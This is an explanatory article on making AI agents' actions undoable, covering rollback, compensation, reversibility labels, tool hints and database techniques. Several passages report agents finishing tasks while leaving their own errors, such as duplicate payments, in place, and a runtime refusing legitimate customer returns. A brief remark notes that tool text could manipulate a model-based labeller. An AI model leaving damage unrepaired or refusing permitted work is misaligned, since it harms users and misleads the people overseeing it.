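# Undoing the actions of AI agents: rollback, compensating actions and irreversible side effects

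## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step. Agents now edit files, change database records, send messages and spend money, and some of these actions are wrong. Existing methods can undo some of them: databases have cancelled half-finished work for decades, and version-control systems keep earlier versions of files. But these methods work only on machines that the operator (the person or organisation running the agent) controls, and agents often act on systems the operator doesn't control, such as an airline's reservation system, a bank's ledger or a stranger's inbox.

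### How an agent acts

According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model emits a structured request, other code carries it out, and the result is returned to the conversation. A request of this kind, such as "send this e-mail to this address", is a tool call. The runtime is the ordinary software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. Every call goes through the runtime first, so the runtime can record, delay or refuse it.

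A tool call returns an answer to the model and often also has a side effect, which is a change in the world. Looking up a calendar returns an answer and changes almost nothing. Sending an e-mail returns only a confirmation ("sent"), but its side effect may matter a great deal. *Agentic Transaction* (2026), which proposes bringing database guarantees to agents, describes a run as a sequence of steps, each a triple (c, a, f) of the context the model had, the action it took and the feedback that came back. The triple has no separate element for the side effect, and the model learns about it only through the feedback, which can be misleading. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message.

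### Restoring, countering, preventing

People use "undo" for three different operations.

Restoring, which engineers call rollback, means returning state to exactly what it was. For example, if an agent overwrites a file, the operator can copy the previous version back. Rollback requires a saved copy of the old version and control over where the state is stored.

Countering an effect means leaving it in the history and taking a new action to offset it, called a compensating action. For example, an agent might refund a charge or send a correction after a wrong e-mail. Countering nearly always leaves some residue, which is whatever remains after an attempt to undo. After a refund, the bank statement shows both the charge and the refund, whereas a true restoration would leave neither.

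Preventing an effect means stopping it before it gets out. For example, someone might read an e-mail while it is still in a queue and delete it. Strictly, there is nothing to undo, but it feels the same to the user. Gmail's 30-second "undo send" works this way. Keeping an effect in a queue until someone has checked the work behind it is called holding, and it adds a delay.

To restore the earlier state, a builder needs to have copied it before the action, and to prevent the action, a builder needs to have a queue already in place. Only countering can begin afterwards, and only if the other party offers a way to do it.

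### The system boundary

Whether an action can be rolled back, compensated for or not undone at all depends mostly on who holds the state it changed. The system boundary encloses everything the operator can restore without anyone else's cooperation. The operator's own files, databases and virtual machines are inside it, while an airline's records and the memory of a person who has read a message are outside.

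In *GoEx*, a design for an agent runtime, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that whether an action can be undone depends on access rights. Undoing is feasible with root access to a file system or a database, but may not be with an ordinary account at a mail service. They also show that developers can make a few more actions reversible. If the runtime saves a local copy of an email before the agent deletes it, the deletion becomes recoverable, though the runtime then has extra state to maintain.

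The wall of an agent's container and the coverage of a product's undo button can both look like the system boundary, but they are different from it. Many operators run their agents in containers, which are isolated environments. A containerised agent with a connection to Gmail can still send e-mail, as the blogger miclchen points out in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, so the container protects the machine but not the rest of the world. An undo button may also cover only some of the changes within the system. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the rewind feature reverses file edits that the agent makes directly, but Anthropic documents that it does not track files that shell commands modify. Both kinds of change are on the same disk, and the operator could restore either from a backup, but the rewind feature reverses only the direct edits.

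*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits an agent's state into the model's context and the changes its actions have made in the world. The context is text, so the runtime can always cut it back to an earlier point. Notes the agent has saved to a file are ordinary data, and somebody has to restore them separately. Changes to the world can be only partly reversed, and some resources, such as the computing and time already spent, can never be recovered. Better models do not remove these limits because, as Zhai and colleagues put it, no improved planner can unsend a delivered e-mail.

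Many agent frameworks offer a "return to checkpoint" function that restores the conversation and nothing else. If the agent paid an invoice after the checkpoint, its context no longer contains any trace of the payment, and the invoice looks unpaid. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, warns that a system will send the payment again if it reverts its internal store without tracking which outside effects were irreversible.

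### A trip that goes wrong

An invented example makes the differences concrete. An agent has to arrange a trip. It books a flight for $420, fully refundable for 24 hours, and then a hotel room for $300, with a cancellation fee of $45. Next it is to book a rental car, and last to e-mail the traveller the itinerary. The car booking fails. (The case is close to one that Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use to motivate their own runtime.)

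| Item | Where things stand | What undoing would take |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Seat reserved, $420 charged | A cancellation that reaches the airline within 24 hours; $420 returns |
| Hotel | Room reserved, $300 charged | A cancellation; $255 returns and $45 does not |
| Car | The agent has an error message | Nothing, if the booking really failed; somebody must first find out |
| E-mail | Unsent, if the agent kept to this order | Dropping the message; after sending, only a second e-mail |
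| Agent's memory | Holds the calls and their results | Cutting back the context, once the booking references are safe elsewhere |

The agent has spent $720. At best, $675 comes back, leaving a $45 loss and a few lines on a card statement. After 24 hours, the flight refund also lapses. Strict rollback can't undo any of the bookings, because the airline and the hotel hold the records and the operator can only ask them to reverse the bookings.

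Undoing may also not be the right choice. The traveller might be happy to keep the flight and the room and take a train from the airport, but the runtime can't take that into account unless somebody has recorded it. And if the agent had sent its e-mail first, the traveller might already have bought theatre tickets for the second evening, and cancelling the flight and the room would not undo that purchase.

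### The problem before agents

Jim Gray, a database researcher then at Tandem Computers, used nearly the same travel booking example in *The Transaction Concept* (1981). He took the idea of a transaction from contract law, where either all parties are bound or none are. In a computer, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The commit is the moment from which those changes are permanent or visible to others. Before the commit, the system can drop all the changes. After it, Gray wrote, only further transactions can alter the effects. For example, if an employer has underpaid someone, the remedy is another payment. Some actions, such as a cash dispenser handing out money, cannot be reversed at all, so the system must put them off until the commit.

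Gray then applied the transaction concept to a human travel agent who arranges flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer who may cancel, and found that it "crumbles". Each dealing with an airline is a complete transaction on the airline's side, and the travel agent cannot undo it alone. Gray sketched a solution in which each finished step returns the name and parameters of its own compensating transaction. A log stores these, and the travel agent cancels the trip by running them. If all else failed, the compensating transaction might send a person a plea for help. Six years later, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced the term "saga", still in use, for such a sequence of separately committed steps with compensations for a partial run.

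### What agents make harder

Gray thought that supplying compensating transactions would be little burden, because most applications already had them. A programmer knew the steps and could write the reversal of each. With an agent, the model picks the steps and their order at run time. It may book the hotel first, or twice, or e-mail the traveller halfway through. Nobody can write and test a reversal of the whole sequence in advance, so the runtime has to record each action as it happens and have a way to undo calls to every tool, whatever arguments the model supplies. *POLAR* (2026), a system for assessing the risk of tool calls, describes two attempts at this. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions while the workflow is being set up. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, which a separate undo agent reverses.

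It is also harder to notice that something needs undoing. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the on-call channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, but the combination leaks the key, so a check that looks at one call at a time would miss the leak.

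*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that developers using a framework such as LangGraph can prompt the agent to recover, and the agent then does its best to undo failed operations, inferring what it needs from the context and the tool descriptions. This leaves the repair to the agent that made the mistake, and the evidence on how well that works is discouraging. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error during an ordinary task, restored each one, and let 12 models carry on from there. The best model fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with written repair guidance. Models often completed the task without repairing the error. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

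Those percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because they count all 129 errors, including 15 that were provably impossible to fix and another 57 with no known fix. Most runs also began from another model's error, which may differ from facing one's own. But the gap persists among errors that certainly had a fix. In one of the three test environments, telling the models that they had erred, or where, made almost no difference, while repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs. This is probably the study's most useful result for builders, because it suggests that much of what the models lacked was a worked-out way to repair the error, which a runtime can supply.

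*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Among 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, against 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Self-repair evidently happens often enough to be useful. Part of the difference may be that easy tasks are easier both to finish and to repair. The AppWorld runs also show that an agent can finish a task and still leave damage behind.

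### GoEx and the runtimes after it

GoEx, from a group mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early proposal to build undoing into the runtime. Patil and colleagues observed that people are bad at checking code before it runs and better at judging its results. They therefore proposed letting the agent act first and having a person validate the result afterwards, provided that either the runtime can undo the action or the user has limited in advance how much harm the action can do, which they call damage confinement.

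For calls to outside services, GoEx looks up the reverse of each call in a table. If the table has no entry, GoEx asks the model to write a reverse call and records whether it worked, on the principle that the model should be wrong at most once. Developers who want guarantees can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the calls in it. For databases and files, the user can choose a reversal that the model writes, which GoEx can first test in an isolated container. Alternatively, the user can choose the stronger guarantees of database transactions or the version-control system Git.

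Damage confinement is the weaker of GoEx's two safeguards. In the version the paper describes, GoEx searches the user's prompt for the name of a service and releases only the matching credentials, so a request to send a Slack message does not give the agent access to the user's bank account. But the paper's opening example is an assistant that sends a sensitive e-mail to the wrong person, and an agent with permission to send e-mail can still do that. Withholding the permission prevents the mistake but also stops the agent from sending any e-mail. GoEx's definition of undo is also generous, since it includes deleting a Slack message that people in the channel may already have read. Deletion counters the message but leaves any effects of its having been read.

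Patil and colleagues presented GoEx as a position and an open-source design, and reported no measurements. They conceded that checking afterwards is not always preferable, and that for the audit report one might rather inspect the process. In the trip example, GoEx could cancel the flight and the hotel if the table had the right entries, but it would have to either allow the e-mail to be sent or forbid it from the start.

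Later projects built and tested runtimes of this general kind, but mostly gave up carrying out every action immediately. Atomix makes reservations at once and cancels them if the work fails, but holds the confirmation e-mail until the whole booking can be finalized. Cordon applies local changes to a shadow copy and keeps outgoing messages in an outbox until it has validated the whole task. Such systems remain uncommon in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* counted 435 works, of which 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

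## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Atomix can reserve a seat immediately and hold back the confirmation e-mail only because someone has labeled each tool with the kind of effect it has. The runtime needs these labels before the agent makes its first call. Depending on the label, the runtime might run the call immediately, save the old state first, queue the effect or ask a person. If a label marks an effect as easier to undo than it is, the effect happens before anyone has checked it.

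The published labelling schemes agree that reading a file needs no undoing and that dispensing cash can't be undone. They differ on many of the actions in between, including sending e-mail.

### Classes of action

Gray's 1981 paper sorted actions by whether the system must, and can, undo them if a transaction fails. The system doesn't need to undo unprotected actions, such as writes to a temporary file. It can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates. It cannot undo real actions, such as handing out cash. Gray's compensating transactions don't have their own class because they run after a commit, and the classes describe what happens before it.

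More recent schemes add a class for actions that a later action can counter. Zhai and colleagues have four classes:

- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file or querying a database.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Their example is creating a file, which deleting the file undoes.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but some follow-up leaves the world in an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
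- Irreversible actions have no follow-up, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

"Read-only" is a safer name than "idempotent" for this scheme's category of actions that never need undoing. Elsewhere in computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file qualifies because the second deletion changes nothing, even though the first removes the file. A builder who took the label from a tool's documentation would make the serious mistake of marking deletion as an action that never needs undoing.

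*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into three classes: reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Its prototype, TaskVM, is for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. When a user asks for a rollback, TaskVM undoes reversible actions by clicking through the application (for example, to clear a form), sends cancellation notes for compensatable ones, and marks irreversible ones as locked so that nobody expects them to be undone. TaskVM restored an earlier state in 4 of the 6 benchmark trials that called for it, while two agents with no restore function did so in none of 3 and none of 5. There were too few trials to show much about reliability.

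The three recent schemes do not all classify e-mail the same way. Zhai and colleagues call a sent e-mail compensable because the agent can send a correction, and Yang and colleagues treat an erroneous notification the same way. *POLAR*, which scores each action between 0 and 1, gives outgoing e-mail a 0. A runtime that followed either of the first two schemes would send the message and correct it later, while one that followed *POLAR* would refuse to send it.

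A correction is adequate if an e-mail gave the wrong meeting room, but useless if it sent a salary list to a stranger. A general "send e-mail" tool has to be labelled before anyone knows what a message will contain, so "irreversible" is the safer default. The operator can then relax the label for narrow cases, such as reminders to colleagues from a fixed template.

Zhai and colleagues also use their classes to calculate a task's reversibility ratio, the share of its available tools that are read-only or reversible. They tested this in a simulation where the user changed the instructions partway through and a language model scored the final result from 1 to 5. Their recovery method scored 3.70 with a ratio of 1.0 and 2.92 with a ratio of 0.25. Part of that decline is unrelated to undoing actions, because the score of an agent that knew the final instructions from the start also fell, from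 3.89 to 3.36.

The ratio is a rough guide at best because it counts tools, not calls. An agent with nine read-only tools and one e-mail tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether it sends one message or a thousand. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions with an unavoidable cost, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

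### A stricter definition

Researchers in automated planning, where programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, define reversibility more exactly. An action *a* is reversible in state *s* if some sequence of available actions leads back to *s* from γ(*s*, *a*), the state that results from taking *a* in *s*. *Undoing the Effects of Action Sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) studied such sequences as "reverse plans".

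Later work examined how widely a reverse plan applies. An action is universally reversible if a reverse plan exists for every state in which the action is possible, and uniformly reversible if the same plan works each time. Chrpa, Morak and Faber (2024), in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, extended these ideas to actions with uncertain outcomes. Reversibility is weak if an attempted reversal can succeed and strong if it is sure to succeed. Most calls to outside services are only weakly reversible because the cancellation request can fail.

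If the same reversal works in every state, builders can write it into a table once. If the reversal depends on the earlier state, the runtime has to record that state before the call. For example, undoing a file overwrite means writing back the old contents, which differ every time.

Zhai and colleagues give setting and unsetting a flag as an example of an exact inverse, but if the flag was already set when the agent set it, unsetting it doesn't restore the earlier state. Similarly, if creating a file replaced an existing one of the same name, deleting the new file doesn't bring back the old one. A runtime can avoid this by reading the old value before the action and restoring that value to undo it.

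The definition also requires deciding what counts as part of the state, because no action is reversible if the state includes the clock and the log. *POLAR* lists the fields that matter for each kind of record. On that basis, it does not classify rebooking as an exact inverse of cancelling a flight, because the new booking gets a new reservation number. The change may not matter to the traveller, but it matters to an expense system that stored the old number.

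A yes-or-no definition treats all irreversible actions alike. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, instead measured how many options an action destroys. They wanted a penalty that would train an agent to avoid unnecessary side effects. Let *b* be the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing, *s* the actual state, and R(*x*; *y*) a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. The penalty is

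d(*s*; *b*) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(*b*; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| possible states *y*. Options that the agent gains don't offset the ones it loses.

Suppose a folder holds three files and the agent can delete files but not restore them. Each file is either present or gone, so the folder has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them before it deletes anything. After it deletes one file, it can no longer reach four of the eight, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it deletes all three, it can no longer reach seven, and the penalty is 7/8. If the operator has a snapshot and lets the agent restore from it, the penalty is 0 in both cases.

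This measure reflects the intuition that some losses are worse than others, but nobody could calculate it for an agent with a mailbox and a bank account, because nobody can list all the possible states. It also gives every state the same weight, so losing three scratch files counts as much as losing three contracts.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) tried to learn reversibility from experience. In *There Is No Turning Back*, they trained a model to guess which of two observations came first in an agent's history. If one nearly always precedes the other, the step between them is probably irreversible. The method needs no human labels, which suited agents learning in simulated environments, but it suits tool-calling agents less well because they would have to cause many irreversible effects to learn from them. It can also treat rarely undone actions as irreversible. For example, if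 nobody cancels a certain subscription, cancelling will look impossible.

### The same action, different labels

In the planning definition, whether an action is reversible depends on the state in which it is taken. Tool labels most often omit this part of the definition. Deleting a file is reversible only if a snapshot contains it, so the same tool call can be reversible in one state and irreversible in another.

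An action's label can also change over time, as the flight's does in the trip example once its refund lapses. A snapshot is useful only until the operator's clean-up job deletes it. Undoing an action also tends to do more damage as later work builds on it. Restoring yesterday's version of a document discards today's edits along with the agent's mistake, so a reversal that would have lost no other work in the first minute may be unacceptable by the next afternoon.

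Whether an action can be undone depends partly on whether the agent or the operator has permission to reverse it. An agent may have permission to create a user account but not to remove one. Someone else with that permission can still delete the account, but the action then counts as reversible only if that person can be reached before the account does any harm.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who has already seen the result. A wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet is easy to correct until a colleague copies it into a budget. After that, restoring the spreadsheet leaves the error in the budget. In principle a runtime could check whether anyone has opened the document, but many services don't provide that information.

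An action's label can also depend on what the agent did earlier. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool labels, whether a tool that searches e-mail is safe depends on the agent's other tools. If the agent has read private data, a later message to an outside address could leak it, and no correction can undo the leak. The same message might need only an apology if the agent had read only public pages.

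For agents that click and type, a fixed reversibility label per tool is nearly meaningless, because one click might tick a box in an unsent form and the next might submit a payment. Yang and colleagues therefore label each action rather than the "click" tool as a whole.

A builder needs a default label for each tool and a few rules that adjust the label when the tool is called. It is useful to record the action that would undo the call, the deadline for undoing it, the expected cost, the permission needed and any saved copy the undo relies on. If one of these is missing, the runtime should use a more cautious label.

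### A graded score

*POLAR* does part of this sorting by calculation. A human curator first records, for each tool that changes something, how its effect relates to other tools. Before each call to one of these tools, the system rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls, looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed call, and scores that sequence.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score of the step |
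|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool undoes the change | An exactly matching pair of tools | *w* |
| Bounded reversal | The same tool can reverse its change while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another action counters the effect at a named loss | Changing flights and paying the price difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
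| Consumption | The call uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External effect | The result leaves the system | E-mail, or a handover to a human agent | 0 |

Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1, and the loss is a fraction that the curator sets for each type of cost. A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. Under the standard policy, POLAR refuses any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo sequence.

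If the curator sets *w* to 0.95 for every action in the trip and uses the cancellation fee as the loss, the refundable flight scores 0.95 × (1 − 0) = 0.95. The hotel keeps $45 of $300, a loss of 0.15, so it scores 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 and just passes. With a $50 fee it would score 0.79, and POLAR would refuse it. The e-mail scores 0, and if the agent proposed all three actions together, the sequence would also score 0.

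The weakest-step rule keeps nine harmless steps from hiding an irreversible one, as an average could, but it doesn't account for losses that add up. Ten hotel rooms with the same terms score 0.81, the same as one room, although cancelling all ten would cost $450. POLAR adds up losses, but only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed. The compensation entry also has no deadline field, so someone would have to change the entry when the flight's 24 hours run out.

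The order of the curator's questions creates another weakness. The authoring guide starts with whether an exact inverse exists and ends with whether the result leaves the system, and the first match decides the label. Creating a calendar event has an inverse, deleting it, so the guide would label it reversible even if it also e-mails invitations to twenty people. Builders should ask the questions in reverse order. When a tool has several effects, the worst one should set the label.

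*POLAR* was tested on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, with six models in three domains. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, compared with an agent without a check. The gains were largest for weaker models in the airline domain, where four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There POLAR often refused returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted, because the curator had marked them as having an external effect.

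A further test makes it doubtful that the scoring caused the gains. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so POLAR refused almost every change when it could use only exact inverses. The gain was still 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of relations. For qwen3-8B, the only model tested, refusing nearly everything worked about as well as working out what was reversible. The task score doesn't count prevented harm, so the refusals may have had benefits, but the experiment provides no evidence of any.

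The 0.80 cut-off matters a great deal in some domains. In a log of 996 decisions for which POLAR had found at least one undo sequence, all of the airline decisions passed at 0.50, 36.6% at 0.80, and only 17.6% at 0.85. Every retail decision passed at all three cut-offs. A number such as 0.81 is less precise than it looks because it depends on a curator's guess, and nobody has tied the cut-off to actual losses. Most operators would find it easier to check a label that gives a cost in dollars and a deadline.

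### Who assigns the label

The author of a tool knows what it does and can label it once for everybody. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which programs offer tools to agents, has four yes-or-no hints for this purpose. The Model Context Protocol post gives their names and defaults:

| Hint | What a "true" value means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
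| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something and not merely add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | true |

A tool with no hints therefore gets the most cautious treatment, provided the program running the agent follows the defaults. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the 28 July 2026 revision lists no change to these hints. But the revision stopped the list of tools from varying between connections, so a server can't use the list to change a hint based on what has happened in one connection.

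None of the four hints indicates whether an action can be undone. Sending an e-mail only adds a message, so a developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for an e-mail tool, even though nobody can take back a sent e-mail. Moving a file to a recycle bin might count as destructive, although the user can restore it in seconds. A builder can use the hints to find read-only tools, but has to work out reversibility separately.

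Developers also interpret the hints differently. The toolkit documentation from Nuxt, a web-development framework, marks a sample tool that updates a record as non-destructive, though overwriting a value can lose the old one. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software vendor Outreach, defines a destructive tool as one that may modify or destroy data, which would include the same update. Outreach marks all of its tools as open-world because they all contact its own servers, so that hint doesn't help its customers distinguish between them.

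The hints may also be false. A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only, so the standard requires programs to distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# developers, warns against basing any decision about tool use on such hints. According to the March post, many servers supply no hints, and programs differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A Model Context Protocol working group is considering whether to allow labels that a server sets at run time.

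A runtime can use untrusted hints safely by letting them make its treatment of a tool stricter but never looser. If a server falsely marks a tool as destructive, the runtime asks the user to confirm unnecessarily, but if it falsely marks one as read-only, the runtime ignores the claim and asks anyway.

The integrator, meaning whoever connects the tools to the agent, is usually in the best position to decide which actions can be undone. The integrator knows whether backups exist, which account the agent uses and what the hotel's cancellation terms are, none of which the tool's author can know. This takes labour. *POLAR*, for example, needs a hand-written set of relations for every domain, and its evaluation didn't measure how long they took to write or how many were wrong. A single missing entry can let a bad call through.

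Policy rules can then adjust the integrator's label as circumstances change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a policy engine that tracks the session, so it can block a message to an outside address after the agent has read confidential material. Besides allowing or denying a call, the engine can pause it, pass it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the arguments, postpone the call or roll back an effect. In Tallam's reference implementation, a decision took a few microseconds, so rules of this kind add almost no delay. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent.

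A language model can label a call that nobody anticipated, and it can read the content of a message. But it may be wrong in ways that are hard to predict, and text in a tool's documentation could manipulate it. *POLAR* lets a model draft entries for new tools, but the drafts have no effect until the curator approves them. Its evaluation didn't use this feature.

The same evaluation indirectly compares hand-written labels with a model's judgment, because one of the alternatives to POLAR was a language-model critic that read the conversation and approved or blocked each call that would change something. POLAR had the higher average task score for all six models in the airline domain, and the critic had the higher score in 10 of the other 12 combinations of model and domain. The critic was adapted from an earlier system and judged more than reversibility, so these scores are weak evidence about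 which of the two labels actions better. They do suggest that context missing from a fixed label, such as what the customer asked for, is useful.

Direct measurements of how accurate the labels are remain missing. *POLAR* has no independent record of which blocked calls were harmful, and Zhai and colleagues assigned the labels to their simulated tools themselves, so those labels could hardly be wrong. Users nevertheless appear to rely on such labels. In a study with 37 participants, Yang and colleagues found that people felt more able to recover from mistakes, and trusted the agent more, with TaskVM than with a chat interface, although the agent's actions were the same in both. The labels may explain only part of this, since TaskVM differs from a chat interface in several other ways. If the labels are wrong, the added trust will do harm.

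### Ten tools labelled

The table below applies these ideas to an invented office agent that also books travel. Each row describes a call in a particular setting, because the label depends on the setting.

| Call and setting | Label | Time limit | Cost of undoing | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a calendar | Read-only | None | None | Run at once; note whether the contents are private |
| Edit a file covered by a snapshot | Reversible | Until the snapshot expires | Later edits to the file | Run at once |
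| Delete a file with no other copy | Irreversible | None | Not possible | Copy it first, which makes the deletion reversible; otherwise ask |
| Change a customer record in the operator's database | Reversible before the commit, compensable after it | The commit | Little before; afterwards, checking who used the wrong value | Save the old value; check before committing |
| Run an arbitrary shell command | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Treat as irreversible unless it runs in a snapshotted machine without network access |
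| Give a contractor access to a folder | Reversible setting, irreversible disclosure | Until the contractor opens a file | Not possible for copied files | Limit to the files needed, with an expiry date; ask if they are confidential |
| Book a $420 refundable flight | Compensable | 24 hours | Nothing but lines on a statement | Run within a spending limit; store the reference and the deadline |
| Book a $300 hotel room | Compensable | The hotel's cancellation deadline | $45 | Run if the fee is within the limit; otherwise ask |
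| Send an e-mail to a customer | Irreversible | Seconds, if the mail service delays sending | A correction, which may not be adequate | Hold until somebody has checked the work |
| Pay a new supplier by bank transfer | Irreversible | Depends on the bank and the recipient | Possibly the full amount | Hold; a person approves the amount and the account |

The deletion row is the easiest to improve. Copying a file first takes a moment and moves the action from the worst class to nearly the best, so a runtime should try this before it interrupts anyone. If the agent can't make a copy, as with a record in somebody else's system, the runtime has to ask someone before the agent deletes anything.

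Shell commands are the hardest actions to sort, because they can do almost anything. A command might list a directory or send its entire contents to a stranger, and reading it in advance won't always reveal which. Restricting the environment works better than classifying the command's text. Even a destructive command is reversible if it runs on a machine that has no network connection and that the operator can restore.

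A one-word label is sometimes not enough, as when an agent gives a contractor access to a folder. The setting is easy to change back, so a tool author might call the tool reversible, but revoking access doesn't undo the disclosure of what the contractor has already read. The label should cover both the setting and the disclosure, and the runtime should follow the stricter part and treat the action as irreversible.

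The two bookings need attention both before and after the call. A runtime that stores the flight's deadline can do the check sooner, or cancel the flight while it is still refundable. If the agent waits two days for a person to approve the hotel, the flight's label will have changed before the answer arrives.

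## Undoing changes to stored data

A database can cancel a change by itself only until the transaction commits. Afterwards, somebody has to find the old value and write it back, and by then other people may have used the new one. Putting off the commit until somebody has checked the agent's work is difficult because agents take minutes and databases work best with transactions that last milliseconds.

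### How a database cancels an unfinished transaction

Suppose an agent moves 30 chairs from warehouse A, which has 100, to warehouse B, which has 20. The database has to change two rows, and a failure between the two changes would lose 30 chairs. A database that overwrites rows in place works like this:

1. The program begins a transaction, and the database gives it a number, say 7.
2. The database locks row A, so no other transaction can change it.
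3. It adds a record to its log, a file that it only appends to: transaction 7, row A, old value 100, new value 70.
4. It changes row A to 70 in memory.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for row B, with the old value 20 and the new value 50.
6. At the commit, it adds a commit record, waits until the log is safely on disk, reports success and releases the locks.

If the program cancels or crashes before step 6, the database reads the records of transaction 7 in reverse order and restores the old values, first 20 in row B, then 100 in row A. The part of each record that holds the old value is called the undo record.

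The log record has to reach the disk before the changed row does, a rule called write-ahead logging. To free memory, databases often write changed rows to disk before the transaction commits. If the power failed after the 70 reached the disk but before its log record did, the old value of 100 would be lost. After a crash, the database repeats the logged changes that had not reached the disk, then undoes every change made by a transaction without a commit record.

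A program can also set a savepoint, which is a marker inside a transaction, and roll back to it without undoing earlier changes. If warehouse B is full, the program can roll back to a savepoint set after the change to row A and try warehouse C.

Other databases, including PostgreSQL, keep several versions of each row. An update writes a new version beside the old one, and other users continue to read the old one until the transaction commits. To cancel a transaction, the database marks it as aborted. Other transactions then ignore the versions it wrote, and a clean-up process deletes them later. Cancelling is almost instant, however much the transaction changed. Readers don't wait for writers, but two transactions still can't change the same row at once.

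### Why one transaction can't hold a whole task

If the agent changes a stock row and then needs ten model turns of eight seconds each before it commits, it holds the lock on that row for 80 seconds. Ordinary software might hold it for 5 milliseconds. If customers' orders need the same row five times a second, 400 orders will be waiting or have timed out by the time the agent commits.

Eight seconds is realistic. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an agent without their runtime averaged 25.55 seconds over 45 workflows and made 162 model calls in all. That is 3.6 calls per workflow and about 7 seconds per call, including tool time. The lock lasts far longer if a person has to approve the work, for example 1,200 seconds if the approval takes 20 minutes.

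Row versions don't solve this, because the orders in the example update the row rather than just read it. A long transaction also stops the clean-up process from deleting old versions that the transaction might still need, so the tables grow. A transaction normally belongs to one connection, so a reviewer on another connection can't see the uncommitted work, and if the runtime restarts, the database cancels the whole transaction.

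Savepoints don't help either. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test suite for databases that agents use, argues that nested transactions lack the lasting isolation agents need and can't manage several attempts side by side. A transaction also covers only the databases that take part in it, even when a protocol such as two-phase commit joins several together.

### Short transactions

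The simplest substitute for one long transaction is to let the agent read and plan outside any transaction and to give each tool call that writes data its own short transaction. The data may have changed since the agent read it, so each row needs a version number. For example, if the agent reads a stock row at version 12, the tool updates it 80 seconds later only if it is still at version 12. Otherwise the tool changes nothing and the agent has to read the row again.

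On a row that changes often, another write would nearly always get in before the agent's. A better tool there makes a relative change, such as "subtract 30 if at least 30 remain", which is correct whatever happened in the meantime.

Short transactions remove the locking problem, but the task as a whole can no longer be rolled back. If the agent makes a mistake in its ninth call, the first eight have already committed.

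### Working on a branch

A database branch is a writable copy that shares its unchanged data with the original. The agent can work on the branch for any length of time. A reviewer then looks at the rows that differ, and a merge applies the accepted changes to the live database.

A database that never overwrites its files can create branches quickly and with little extra storage, because a new branch is only a new list of existing files. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added such branches to MatrixOne, a cloud database. Branching a 100 GB test table took 0.2 seconds and about 300 KB, while a full copy took nearly two minutes and 34 GB. Finding the differences after 1,000 changed rows took 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an equivalent query. With a million changed rows it took 3.27 seconds, and merging them took 16 seconds. Tables without a primary key, the column that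 identifies each row, were slower, at 69 seconds for the largest merge. All but one of the paper's contributors work for MatrixOne's maker, but the speed is easy to explain because the system reads only what has changed.

The live database keeps changing while the agent works, so replacing it with the branch would discard every order and edit made to it since the branch began. Git4Data instead compares the live table and the branch with their common starting point. If only one of them changed a row, Git4Data keeps that change. If both changed it differently, Git4Data follows the operator's chosen policy, which can be to abort the merge, keep the live row or take the branch's row.

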